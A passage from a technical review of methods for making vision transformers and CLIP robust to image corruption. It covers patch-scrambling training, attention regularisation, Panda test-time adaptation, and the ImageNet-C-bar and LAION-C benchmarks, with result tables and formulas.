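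*PatchDropout* deletes the tokens of random patches during training. This improved robustness to missing content, the same kind of damage the models were trained on. The RSPC variant that drops patches gives a rough idea of how much this might help when the whole image is corrupted. It gained only 0.5 points on ImageNet-C, even though it also used an alignment loss and chose its patches carefully.

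CODI, a more recent related method by Dai and colleagues (2026), matches features during pre-training, using no labels and masking patches at random.

### Changing the attention instead of the images

In a second paper, *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers*, Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2023) obtained gains of the same size without corrupting any patches in training. They observed that in many transformers nearly all tokens attend to the same few patches, which they call token overfocusing. When they added noise to an image, the tokens could attend to an entirely different set of patches.

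Their remedy has two parts. The first, token-aware average pooling, averages each token with its neighbours before the attention step, so that the tokens around a patch also carry its information. For each token, a small predictor sets the spacing of the neighbours or leaves the token unchanged. A fixed average over 3 by 3 tokens lowered FAN-B-Hybrid's ImageNet-C error by 0.5 points but also lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 points. The adaptive version lowered the error by 1.2 points and raised clean accuracy by 0.4.

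The second part is an extra loss that penalises tokens for attending to the same patches. Let A_i be the attention weights of token *i* after setting all weights below 2/*N* to zero, where *N* is the number of tokens, and let Ā be the average of these vectors over all tokens. For each layer the loss is

$$L_{\text{ADL}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{A_i\cdot\bar{A}}{\lVert A_i\rVert\,\lVert\bar{A}\rVert}$$

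The loss is 1 if all 196 tokens attend to the same patches in the same proportions, and 1/√196, or about 0.07, if every token attends only to itself.

Training with this loss did push attention towards the second case. The attention maps show a diagonal line, which means that many tokens attend mainly to themselves. Attention also became much more similar between clean and noisy images, partly because a token that attends to itself whatever the image shows has a stable attention map. Such a map is therefore little evidence of how well the model picks out reliable patches. However, damage in one patch can't spread as far when tokens attend mainly to themselves.

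These are the ImageNet-C errors of both methods on the same two architectures, with the same baseline figures:

| Training | RVT-B | FAN-B-Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.8 | 46.1 |
| RSPC | 45.7 | 44.5 |
| Adaptive pooling | 45.5 | 44.9 |
| Attention loss | 45.2 | 44.4 |
| Adaptive pooling and attention loss | 44.7 | 43.7 |

The attention loss alone matches or beats RSPC, and it needs no second pass through the model. A gain of this size on ImageNet-C therefore does not require training on corrupted patches. The two methods may still differ on images with only a few damaged patches. Guo and colleagues report results on such images for RSPC but not for the attention loss.

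The methods also differ in which corruptions they help with most. With pooling and the attention loss combined, FAN-B-Hybrid's error on Gaussian noise dropped from 40.1 to 33.9, and the three noise types account for over 40% of the total improvement. The error on elastic distortion, which warps the image, rose slightly. The large gain on noise is curious because this method never trains on extra noise, while RSPC, which does, mostly gained more on the other corruptions.

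### RSPC and negative augmentation compared

The two studies report their results on different scales, mean corruption error for RSPC and plain accuracy for negative augmentation. Zhou and colleagues' tables list both measures for many models, and a one-point drop in mean corruption error goes with a rise of about 0.8 points in accuracy, so RSPC's gains of 1.0 to 1.6 points correspond to roughly 0.8 to 1.3 points of accuracy. The best uniform or L2 penalty on scrambled images gained between 0.8 and 1.6 points of accuracy in each recipe. The contrastive version gained more, but mostly not from the scrambled images.

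The two methods thus seem about equally effective on ImageNet-C, though they were tested in separate experiments. On ImageNet-A, RSPC looks better. It raised RVT-B from 28.5% to 32.1%, whereas negative augmentation raised a ViT-B/16 pre-trained on ImageNet-21k from 28.7% to 29.7%.

Even on a common scale, the gains are not directly comparable. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned a plain ViT-B/16 on images of 384 by 384 pixels. Their weakest baseline classified only 50.8% of the corrupted images correctly, which left plenty of room for improvement. RSPC started from two architectures that other researchers had already optimised for robustness, which makes each further percentage point harder to gain. These models ranged from 7.5 to 92 million parameters, and one of the two architectures had been trained with patch-wise augmentation. However, Qin and colleagues repeated one of their main comparisons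 four times, while the RSPC gains are based on single reported figures and, in part, on baselines for which other groups report stronger results.

A direct test would train the same model with each method separately. Guo and colleagues cite negative augmentation but don't run it, and *EasyRobust*, which implements 27 methods for robust classification, includes neither. Training one model with both methods would also be useful. The two losses are compatible if the scrambling is P-Shuffle or P-Rotate, because a model can learn to keep its features steady when noise covers a few patches and still become unsure when all of them are scrambled. P-Infill would combine poorly with RSPC, because it rewards an uncertain answer when the object is covered, while RSPC rewards features that don't change.

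## Using scrambled patches to correct predictions at test time

Negative augmentation and RSPC both change how a model is trained, but retraining is often impractical. Two common reasons are the computing it requires and the privacy of the original training data (*Bridging CLIP with DINO*, 2026). Test-time adaptation instead adjusts a trained model, or only its predictions, while the model is in use. It uses only the incoming images, without their labels or the original training data.

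Panda, a test-time adaptation method by Deng and colleagues, builds scrambled images from patches of the test images and uses them to estimate how the corruption has shifted the model's features.

### How Panda works

Panda was designed for CLIP, which has one encoder for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a feature vector, and CLIP predicts the class whose description, such as "a photo of a dog", has the vector most similar to the image's. Corruption often shifts image vectors towards particular classes, so CLIP predicts those classes far more often than they occur. Deng and colleagues call this prediction bias. ResNet-50 had a similar problem with black squares, often misclassifying images that contained them as crossword puzzles.

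With the default settings, Panda takes these steps for each batch of 100 test images:

1. It cuts every image, 224 by 224 pixels in size, into 49 blocks of 32 by 32 pixels and puts all 4,900 blocks into one pool.
2. It shuffles the pool and assembles 10 new images from it, using no block twice.
3. It encodes the 100 test images and the 10 scrambled ones.
4. It averages the feature vectors of the scrambled images.
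5. It subtracts a multiple of this average from the feature vector of every test image and classifies the result.

On average, the 49 blocks of a scrambled image come from about 39 different photographs, so the image should show no particular object. If v_i is the feature vector of test image *i* and n_j that of scrambled image *j*, the corrected vector is

$$d_i = v_i - \beta\,\bar{n}, \qquad \bar{n} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} n_j$$

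where *M* is the number of scrambled images and β sets the strength of the correction.

Suppose the features have only two dimensions, and the text vectors are (1, 0) for "dog" and (0, 1) for "car". The score for "dog" is the first number of an image's vector, and the score for "car" is the second. A clean photo of a dog has the vector (5, 2), and a clean photo of a car has (2, 5). Noise adds (0, 4) to both. The dog's vector becomes (5, 6), which CLIP misclassifies as a car, while the car's becomes (2, 9), which CLIP still classifies correctly. Two scrambled images have the vectors (0, 5) and (0, 3), which average (0, 4). Subtracting this average with β = 1 restores the original vectors. With β = 0.5, the dog's vector is (5, 4), which CLIP classifies correctly, but with β = 0.2 it is (5, 5.2), which CLIP still misclassifies as a car.

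### What the subtraction can correct

Because every image in the batch gets the same correction, its effect on the score for class *c*, whose text vector is t_c, is easy to write out:

$$d_i \cdot t_c = v_i \cdot t_c - \beta\,\bar{n}\cdot t_c$$

The last term doesn't depend on the image, so Panda used alone subtracts a fixed amount from each class's score across the whole batch. It subtracts the most from the classes that the scrambled images resemble most. This can counteract a general tendency to answer "car", but it can't recover details that noise has destroyed.

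Deng and colleagues support the subtraction with a theorem about a simplified problem with two classes. An image's feature is a single number, the sum of a class part with variance 1 and an independent corruption part with variance s². The sign of the class part is the true label, and the sign of the sum is the prediction. If the scrambled feature has the same variance as the corruption part, a correlation of *r* with it and no correlation with the class part, the accuracy after subtraction is

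$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{1}{s\sqrt{1-2\beta r+\beta^2}}\right)$$

With s = 2, accuracy is 64.8% without a correction. If r = 0.8, it rises to 72.1% at the best setting, β = 0.8. The gain disappears at β = 1.6, and larger values lower accuracy below 64.8%. Under the formula, the correction therefore helps only when β is less than 2r. The formula also assumes that the scrambled images contain no information about the class, which is the premise in doubt. In the theorem, the subtracted feature varies with each image's corruption, but Panda subtracts the same vector from every image in the batch, so it can remove only what the images share.

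### Gains and running time

Deng and colleagues tested Panda on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C with CLIP's ViT-B/32, and on ImageNet-C with its ViT-B/16, always at severity 5. They used it alone and with nine existing adaptation methods, seven of which update part of the model or its prompts. Tent, the simplest, adjusts the normalisation layers to make the predictions more confident. SAR and DeYO do the same but leave out or play down images whose predictions look unreliable. TPT, TPS and Zero use positive augmentation, making 63 altered copies of each image and keeping the most confident tenth of the resulting predictions. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent without and with Panda:

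| Adaptation method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0 → 61.6 | 31.8 → 33.4 | 24.5 → 26.2 |
| Tent | 62.8 → 71.1 | 35.7 → 38.4 | 25.3 → 28.2 |
| SAR | 63.3 → 70.7 | 39.1 → 41.7 | 31.8 → 32.4 |
| DeYO | 65.5 → 67.2 | 38.0 → 42.1 | 29.0 → 31.2 |
| TPT | 62.2 → 63.5 | 32.1 → 34.3 | 25.2 → 27.1 |
| TPS | 63.7 → 65.6 | 33.1 → 35.1 | 25.1 → 27.2 |
| Zero | 63.2 → 64.9 | 29.5 → 33.3 | 24.6 → 27.1 |

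Accuracy rose by 0.6 to 8.3 points in all 30 combinations, including those not shown here. The standard deviations over five runs were at most 0.4 points, so chance explains little of the gain. Some of it may come from tuning β, because Deng and colleagues tried ten values for each combination and reported the best result, while the methods without Panda have no such setting. But Deng and colleagues also found that Panda helped over a wide range of β values.

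The largest gain came with Tent, probably because the subtraction keeps Tent from reinforcing CLIP's errors. Tent trains the model on its own predictions, so if CLIP already predicts "car" too often, each update can increase that bias. On ImageNet-C's shot noise, Tent alone lowered CLIP's score from 12.6% to 8.3%, while Tent with Panda raised it to 18.8%.

Deng and colleagues also conclude that Panda is more accurate than the methods based on positive augmentation, but the results they list for Panda in that comparison are for Panda combined with Tent. On its own, Panda is less accurate than TPT, TPS and Zero on CIFAR-10-C, 0.3 points ahead of the best of them on CIFAR-100-C, and one point ahead on ImageNet-C. Its advantage in speed is much clearer. CLIP took 17 seconds to classify the CIFAR-10 test images, or 18 with Panda, while Zero took almost 9 minutes and TPT over 22. Adding Panda to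 another method increased the running time by less than 10%, as one would expect from encoding 110 images instead of 100.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) broadly confirmed the gains in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, an independent benchmark of more than 20 adaptation methods in one code base. Panda raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 25.5% to 26.9%, and Tent's from 26.9% to 31.8%. DeYO scored higher without Panda, at 35.0%. CLIP scored 66.7% on intact ImageNet images, so Panda alone recovered only about 3% of the accuracy lost to corruption. It also slightly lowered accuracy on the intact images, to 65.9%.

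On the same benchmark, accuracy on intact images falls much further when CLIP's image encoder is a ResNet-50, from 58% to 45%. The subtraction may not be the cause, because Huang and colleagues list updates to the normalisation layers among their settings for Panda, and BATCLIP, another method that updates these layers, dropped to 36%. Their other figures for Panda may therefore also include the effect of these updates.

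### Do the scrambled images keep the corruption and lose the object?

Panda depends on both halves of this premise. The first half is most plausible for corruptions that look the same across the whole image. Noise, for example, affects every block of a photograph equally, so moving the blocks doesn't change it. Zoom blur, by contrast, spreads outwards from the centre, and scrambling breaks up that pattern. The benchmark results fit this only loosely. Panda gained about 2.1 points on each of the three noise types, 1.4 on zoom blur and 0.8 on snow, and lost 0.1 on brightness. CLIP is also least accurate on noise among these corruptions, which leaves more room for improvement.

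The best evidence that losing the object matters is an ablation in which each scrambled image used blocks from only one photograph. Deng and colleagues found that this did clearly worse than using the shared pool with every method they tried. The experiments on ordinary vision transformers showed that a photograph shuffled on its own keeps textures such as fur or feathers, so subtracting its features probably also removes evidence for the right answer. Mixing blocks from many photographs dilutes that evidence.

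Accuracy stayed about the same as the number of scrambled images varied from one per 100 test images to one per test image. Averaging the scrambled vectors still seems to help, since accuracy fell without it. At the lowest ratio there is only one scrambled vector and nothing to average, so part of the benefit may come from giving all the test images the same correction.

Deng and colleagues did not vary the size of the blocks, which affects how much of an object stays intact. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide before they are enlarged to 224, so a 32-pixel block covers less than 5 by 5 of the original pixels and can hardly show a recognisable part of an object. In an ImageNet photograph, a block of that size can contain a whole eye. The closest evidence on block size comes from DeYO, which also shuffles patches at test time, but for another purpose. In *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time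 Adaptation*, it worked best with a 4 by 4 grid of 56-pixel blocks. That may not be the best size for Panda, which benefits from destroying the object more thoroughly.

Besides corruption, the average of the scrambled images captures the seams between blocks, which may lower the score of classes such as "jigsaw puzzle". It also captures anything else the test images have in common. In the benchmark by Huang and colleagues, Panda raised accuracy on EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs with no added corruption, from 42.0% to 48.9%. It may have done so by removing the effect of the overhead view that all the images share.

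Panda may therefore not need the scrambling. The average feature of the intact test images also contains the shared effect of the corruption, and in a batch with many classes the features of individual objects largely cancel out. Computing this average requires no extra encoding, because the model has to encode those images anyway. Deng and colleagues report no comparison with simply subtracting this average, so it is unknown how much of the gain comes from scrambling.

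### When the correction could fail

The correction can fail when a batch contains several corruptions. In the example with dogs and cars, suppose half the images have the noise that adds (0, 4) and the other half have a blur that adds (4, 0). The scrambled images then average (2, 2), and subtracting this lowers both scores equally. The noisy dog goes from (5, 6) to (3, 4), so the model still classifies it as a car. This could happen when a camera's view changes from fog to glare within one batch.

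When one class dominates a batch, the images share an object as well as the corruption. If nearly every image shows a dog, many of the pooled patches contain fur, and the scrambled images might average (4, 4) instead of (0, 4). The correction then moves the noisy dog to (1, 2), which removes most of the evidence for the right answer. Panda tends to even out predictions across classes, which helps on benchmarks where all classes are equally common but not on a road where almost everything is a car.

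With a single image, the pool holds only that image's 49 blocks, so drawing from it produces an ordinary shuffled photograph. The ablation with blocks from one photograph suggests that this would weaken the correction. Averaging over earlier images might help when a camera delivers one frame at a time, although successive frames usually show much the same scene.

The method is least suited to corruption confined to a few patches. If mud covers five of the 49 blocks in every image, about a tenth of the pool is muddy, so the scrambled images contain about as much mud as the originals, but in different places. A transformer often predicts correctly despite a few damaged patches, and when it doesn't, the harm depends on which part of the object the mud hides. That differs from image to image, so one correction for the whole batch can't undo it. If only some of the images are muddy, the clean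 ones receive the correction too.

Deng and colleagues did not directly test any of these four conditions. Panda outperformed plain Tent at every batch size they tried, from 10 to 500, but they did not test a batch size of one. Their results are averages over 15 corruption types. In the standard protocol, described in *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026), each type forms its own stream of images, so a batch never mixes types. Suitable tests exist for every condition except local damage. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023), which introduced SAR, presents images in class order and also one at a time, and *MixTTA* (2026) combines several corruptions in a batch.

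### Two opposite uses of scrambling

Panda and the training method of Qin and colleagues rest on nearly opposite assumptions about scrambled images. The penalty used by Qin and colleagues helps only if a scrambled image of a dog keeps some misleading cues to its class, because otherwise the model has nothing to unlearn. Panda works best when no such cues survive, since any trace of the dog in the scrambled images makes the subtraction less accurate.

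Both assumptions can be true, because the two methods scramble differently. Qin and colleagues move blocks within one photograph, where all the cues indicate the same class, while Panda mixes patches across a whole batch. The success of one method therefore isn't evidence for the other's assumption. In particular, Panda's gains don't show that texture is a non-robust feature.

DeYO is closer to Qin and colleagues' method. It shuffles each test image separately and compares the predictions before and after. If the model's confidence in its answer barely drops after the shuffle, the answer can't depend much on the object's shape, and DeYO leaves that image out when it updates the model. Deng and colleagues replaced this selection step with Panda's subtraction, which raised accuracy from 65.5% to 68.3% on CIFAR-10-C and from 38.0% to 43.3% on CIFAR-100-C, but only from 29.0% to 29.4% on ImageNet-C.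 Using both steps raised ImageNet-C accuracy to 31.2%, but gave slightly lower accuracy on the two CIFAR sets than subtraction alone.

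## Whether the gains carry over to corruption types not planned for

Most of the evidence for patch-based training comes from ImageNet-C, but images from cameras in use will have corruptions that the benchmark doesn't include. So it matters whether a method helps with unseen corruptions, which neither appear in training nor resemble anything that does. Researchers commonly remove any training augmentation that is also a test corruption. Resemblance is harder to rule out, because transformations that work quite differently can produce similar-looking images.

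Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, demonstrated the problem with a small experiment on CIFAR-10. They trained several networks, each with one kind of augmentation, and tested them on motion blur, which none of the augmentations included. Geometric augmentations, such as shifting the image, lowered the error considerably, while colour changes did not help. The training procedure, taken from AugMix, overlays altered copies of an image, and several slightly shifted copies look like a blur. The networks trained with geometric augmentations had in effect been trained on the test corruption.

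### Measuring resemblance

To put a number on resemblance, Mintun and colleagues use the last hidden layer of a network trained with default augmentation only. If f̂(x) is the list of features this layer computes for image *x*, a transformation *t* gets the vector

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\hat{f}(t(x)) - \hat{f}(x)\right]$$

which is the average change in the features when *t* alters the image. Two transformations resemble each other if their vectors lie close together. An augmentation scheme produces a great many transformations, and the paper measures how near the closest of them comes to the average vector of a corruption:

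$$d = \min_{a \in A}\left\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)] \right\rVert$$

*A* is a large sample of transformations from the scheme, and *c* runs over random instances of the corruption. Suppose a corruption has the average vector (4, 0). One scheme produces the vectors (4, 1), (0, 5) and (−4, 0), and another always produces (2, 0). The first scheme's average is (0, 2), which is about 4.5 away from the corruption's average, but its nearest vector is 1 away. The second scheme's average and nearest vector are both 2 away. Mintun and colleagues' distance uses the nearest vector, so it ranks the first scheme as the better preparation, even though most of that scheme's images look unlike the corruption.

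They chose the nearest vector because a network needs only a few similar examples. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the mixture contained almost no impulse noise.

They then combined nine simple transformations in every possible way and trained a network with each of the 512 resulting augmentation schemes. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. It was 0.90 for impulse noise but only 0.27 for brightness, so distance predicts error poorly for some corruption types.

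A further experiment gives stronger evidence that the gains come from resemblance between the training transformations and the test corruptions. Mintun and colleagues restricted AugMix to a fixed selection of its transformations. Training with only the 100 or so nearest to the test corruptions worked slightly better than the full method. Selecting the most distant ones instead lowered accuracy by about five points.

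### AugMix and Patch Gaussian on ImageNet-C-bar

If resemblance explains much of the progress on ImageNet-C, the gains should be smaller on corruptions that look different. To test this, Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar from 30 new corruptions. They sampled 100,000 candidate sets of ten, all about as hard as ImageNet-C for a network with default augmentation, and kept the ten types that contributed most to the distance from ImageNet-C. These include checkerboards, sparkles, concentric sine waves, refraction patterns and several unusual kinds of noise. They fixed the selection procedure before looking at how any augmentation method performed.

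The table shows ResNet-50's average error as a percentage, without the AlexNet scaling used in the official ImageNet-C score. Each gain is the reduction in error, in percentage points, compared with default augmentation.

| Training | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-C-bar error | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default augmentation | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
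| Stylized ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

AutoAugment learns which combinations of standard transformations to apply, and DeepAugment distorts images by altering the internal features of another network. The two DeepAugment models came pre-trained with different settings, so their gains are approximate.

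Every method loses part of its gain on the new corruptions, but some lose much more than others. AugMix and Patch Gaussian score equally well on ImageNet-C, but on ImageNet-C-bar AugMix keeps about 60% of its gain and Patch Gaussian keeps about an eighth. AugMix combines many different transformations, so at least one of them is more likely to resemble a new corruption.

Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise to square patches of the training images, so it is similar to the methods that train transformers on damaged patches. About three quarters of its small remaining gain on ImageNet-C-bar comes from one noise type, which resembles impulse noise. Training on noisy patches can also make a network worse at handling other damage. On the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, where the imbalance is greater, Patch Gaussian cut the error on that noise from 42.9% to 9.0% but raised the error on chromatic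 aberration, a lens fault that leaves coloured fringes, from 42.9% to 59.5%.

The new corruptions aren't simply harder. Mintun and colleagues also tested five pre-trained models that they considered not mainly dependent on augmentation, and three of them had lower errors on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C. One of the three was a small vision transformer, whose error fell from 44.5% to 41.1%. The paper cites DeiT for this model, but DeiT's training recipe relies heavily on augmentation. If the model is a DeiT, a broad augmentation recipe seems to work well on the new corruptions.

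Mintun and colleagues compare choosing augmentations to an ordinary learning problem, with the augmentations as training data and the corruptions as test data. By this analogy, 15 corruption types make a very small test set, and researchers who tune a method on them need a separate set of types, unlike those 15, for the final test.

### LAION-C and models trained on web images

A second difficulty is that large collections of web images already contain plenty of blur and JPEG compression, so a model trained on hundreds of millions of these images learns from such corruptions even if nobody adds them. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found images like those in ImageNet-C within LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned web images. The FID distance from LAION is about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C, a new benchmark they designed to be less familiar.

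LAION-C applies six artificial distortions at five intensities. Three of them cover the image or change it piece by piece:

- Stickers pastes between 100 and 1,200 small patches from other ImageNet photographs at random positions. Each is 16 by 16 pixels. At the lowest intensity they hide about 66% of the object on average, and at the highest about 92%.
- Geometric Shapes lays 150 to 1,000 overlapping squares, circles, stars and similar figures over the picture, which hide between 62% and 93% of the object.
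- Luminance Checkerboard divides the picture into a 14 by 14 grid and makes neighbouring cells alternately lighter and darker.

The other three disturb the structure of the whole image. Mosaic replaces every small tile with another picture of similar average colour, Glitched shifts segments sideways and separates the colour channels, and Vertical Lines redraws the picture as short coloured strokes.

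Li and colleagues sorted the test images into 16 broad categories, such as dog or boat, so guessing gives 6.25% accuracy. They also tested 19 people, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five intensities. The last row gives the best person's score on each distortion.

| Observer | Stickers | Shapes | Checkerboard | Mosaic | Glitched | Vertical Lines | All six |
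|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G (transformer) | 53.4 | 81.0 | 97.2 | 48.8 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 67.5 |
| ViT-H (transformer) | 24.6 | 64.4 | 88.2 | 45.2 | 69.8 | 51.2 | 57.3 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 17.6 | 42.4 | 71.4 | 46.4 | 62.0 | 42.8 | 47.1 |
| ConvNeXt-XXL (convolutional) | 20.8 | 52.2 | 77.4 | 53.0 | 71.8 | 53.4 | 54.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B (convolutional) | 23.2 | 50.4 | 54.2 | 37.6 | 44.4 | 43.8 | 42.3 |
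| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 7.0 | 21.2 | 23.4 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 18.8 | 19.9 |
| GPT-4o | 36.5 | 54.2 | 80.1 | 42.8 | 65.1 | 45.4 | 54.1 |
| Average person | 29.1 | 34.3 | 53.1 | 50.8 | 71.0 | 43.6 | 47.0 |
| Best person | 35.7 | 40.4 | 63.4 | 58.0 | 78.7 | 55.3 | 55.2 |

ResNet-50 is barely better than guessing on Stickers, but it is also small and trained only on ImageNet. ViT-H and ConvNeXt-XXL are a fairer comparison, since both were pre-trained on the web collection LAION-2B and both score 88.6% on intact ImageNet images. The transformer leads by 10.8 points on the checkerboard, 12.2 on the shapes and 3.8 on the stickers, while the ConvNeXt leads on the three distortions that disrupt the structure of the whole image. This resembles the pattern on partly corrupted images, where transformers do best if some patches stay clean. However, it isn't a general rule, because ConvNeXt-B beats a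 base-size ViT with 32-pixel patches, also pre-trained on LAION-2B, on both shapes and stickers, although that ViT is also less accurate on intact images.

A transformer can do very well on the checkerboard even when its patches don't line up with the cells. A large ViT with 14-pixel patches, which don't match the cells, scores 98.6%. ViT-B/16 scores 71.4%, although its 16 by 16 pixel patches coincide exactly with the cells in an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The large model has other advantages, so these scores don't rule out that alignment helps transformers.

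#### What a high score on Stickers means

EVA-G beats the best person on Stickers by almost 18 points. Li and colleagues suspect that the models recognise the category from bits of background rather than from the object, because the stickers cover almost all of the object at high intensities. For example, water between the stickers makes "boat" a good guess. A driving system can't rely on such background cues to detect a pedestrian behind a hedge.

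Li and colleagues suggest that masked image modelling, which trains a model to predict hidden patches, may also help explain EVA's success. The results for BEiT-v2, another transformer trained this way, are hard to interpret. Its large version scores 43.8% on Stickers but only 11.8% on Geometric Shapes, whereas the human participants and every other model in the main results scored lower on Stickers, so the two figures may have been swapped. Either way, training on hidden patches did not prepare BEiT-v2 well for both kinds of covering.

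Even LAION-C measures robustness to unseen corruption only for models that haven't been trained on it. Li and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-H on more than 336,000 images with the six distortions to check that the distorted images still contained enough information to be classified. The model's accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on Stickers and from 45.2% to 80.6% on Mosaic. They advise against training on LAION-C except for analysis.

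Models' rankings on ImageNet-C still predict their rankings on LAION-C fairly well. Across 40 models, the two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.66, where 1 means identical order. About one pair of models in six is therefore ordered differently on the two benchmarks, which is too many for ImageNet-C to settle a choice between two methods a point apart.

### Occlusion and distortion in vision-language models

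GPT-4o is a vision-language model from 2024, which takes an image and a written question and answers in text. When it answered wrongly on Stickers, it usually named what the stickers showed. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested newer models with open weights and up to 30 billion parameters. Its main comparison covers nine models from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families. It measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions about images altered in 133 ways.

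On MMBench, whose questions depend strongly on the image, the nine models answered 85% to 91% of questions correctly with intact pictures. A resampling operation called upsample lowered accuracy the most for all nine, by 26 to 34 points at its highest setting. Elastic distortion came second, with drops of 23 to 29 points.

Occlusion did less damage than upsampling. Molmo2-4B lost 9.0 points and Qwen3-VL-30B lost 5.7 when the centre of the picture was covered at the highest setting, compared with 33.1 and 29.4 from upsampling. Covering the centre ranked among the five most harmful changes at that setting for only three models, including these two. Part of this tolerance may come from the questions, since a question about the whole scene may not depend on what lies in the centre.

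A mild glass blur, which moves pixels around within a small area, lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on average, while a severe reduction in brightness lowered it by only 1.6. Saxena and colleagues suggest that spatial distortions disturb the contents of patches in a way the vision transformers inside these systems have not learned to handle. That would fit the results on shuffled images, where patches change places but their contents stay intact. The benchmark doesn't compare transformer and convolutional encoders, so it can't show that patches are the cause. Glass blur also lowered accuracy more at its lowest setting than at its highest, so severity levels are an unreliable guide to difficulty for these models.

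These losses don't translate directly to an image classifier. The models still answered about two in five MMBench questions correctly without any image, because the wording and the answer choices give clues, whereas an ImageNet classifier has to choose among 1,000 classes from the picture alone. But the results show that damage to a few regions isn't the main weakness of current systems, and most methods for training on damaged patches address that kind of damage.

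### The evidence for each patch-based method

Negative augmentation's gains on ImageNet-C are more clearly transfer than those of most methods, because practice on the test corruptions can't explain them. Qin and colleagues removed transformations that overlap with ImageNet-C from their positive augmentations, and images with shuffled or rotated patches don't look noisy, foggy or blurred. The most similar corruption in ImageNet-C is glass blur, which displaces pixels. But the penalty trains the model to be unsure about scrambled images, so any resemblance should lower its accuracy on glass blur.

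How widely the benefit transfers is less certain. Qin and colleagues report results averaged over all corruptions and for each severity, but not for each corruption type. An average gain of 1.6 points across 19 types could mean 1.6 points on each, or 10 points on three and almost nothing on the other 16. The small gains on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R make a very narrow effect less likely, because those images contain no synthetic corruption.

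Some of RSPC's gain may come from training on patches that resemble the test corruptions. Guo and colleagues fill patches with random noise, and three of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C are noise. The gain remained when they left those three out, but Mintun and colleagues found that glass blur behaves like noise for the augmentations they examined, including Patch Gaussian. The remaining 12 may therefore still include corruptions that resemble the training patches. The gains on weather effects and on ImageNet-A are better evidence of transfer.

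RSPC's high final accuracies on CIFAR also call for caution because they partly reflect DeepAugment, which Guo and colleagues used to train those models. DeepAugment alone improves scores on corrupted images. A ResNet-50 trained with the same recipe but without RSPC improved from 84.8% to 87.5% on CIFAR-10-C. However, DeepAugment lost over two fifths of its own gain on ImageNet-C-bar. The difference between a transformer with and without RSPC is still informative.

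The most direct evidence is for Patch Mixing, and it is discouraging, since most of ConvNeXt's improvement on swapped squares did not carry over to pasted objects. In LAION-C, Geometric Shapes would be a better test of this method than Stickers, which pastes in patches from other photographs, almost exactly as Patch Mixing does.

Panda computes its correction from the test images, so it has already processed images with a given corruption by the time it corrects a prediction. CLIP, the model it corrects, also learned from web images, which probably included many of ImageNet-C's corruptions.

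The papers that introduced these four methods report no results on ImageNet-C-bar or LAION-C, and the papers that introduced those benchmarks don't include the methods. Negative augmentation, RSPC and Patch Mixing predate LAION-C, but the comparison in its paper covers standard pre-trained models. Patch Gaussian has been tested on ImageNet-C-bar with a ResNet-50, but its sharp drop in performance there may not apply to a transformer that learns to match features instead of labels. The existing models could be tested on both benchmarks without new training.

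Glitched would be the most revealing test for negative augmentation. Its displaced segments look somewhat like the scrambled images that the penalty trains a model to reject, yet the average person still names the right category 71% of the time. If the trained model gains accuracy on fog and noise but loses it on Glitched, the penalty has made it reject some images that people can still recognise.
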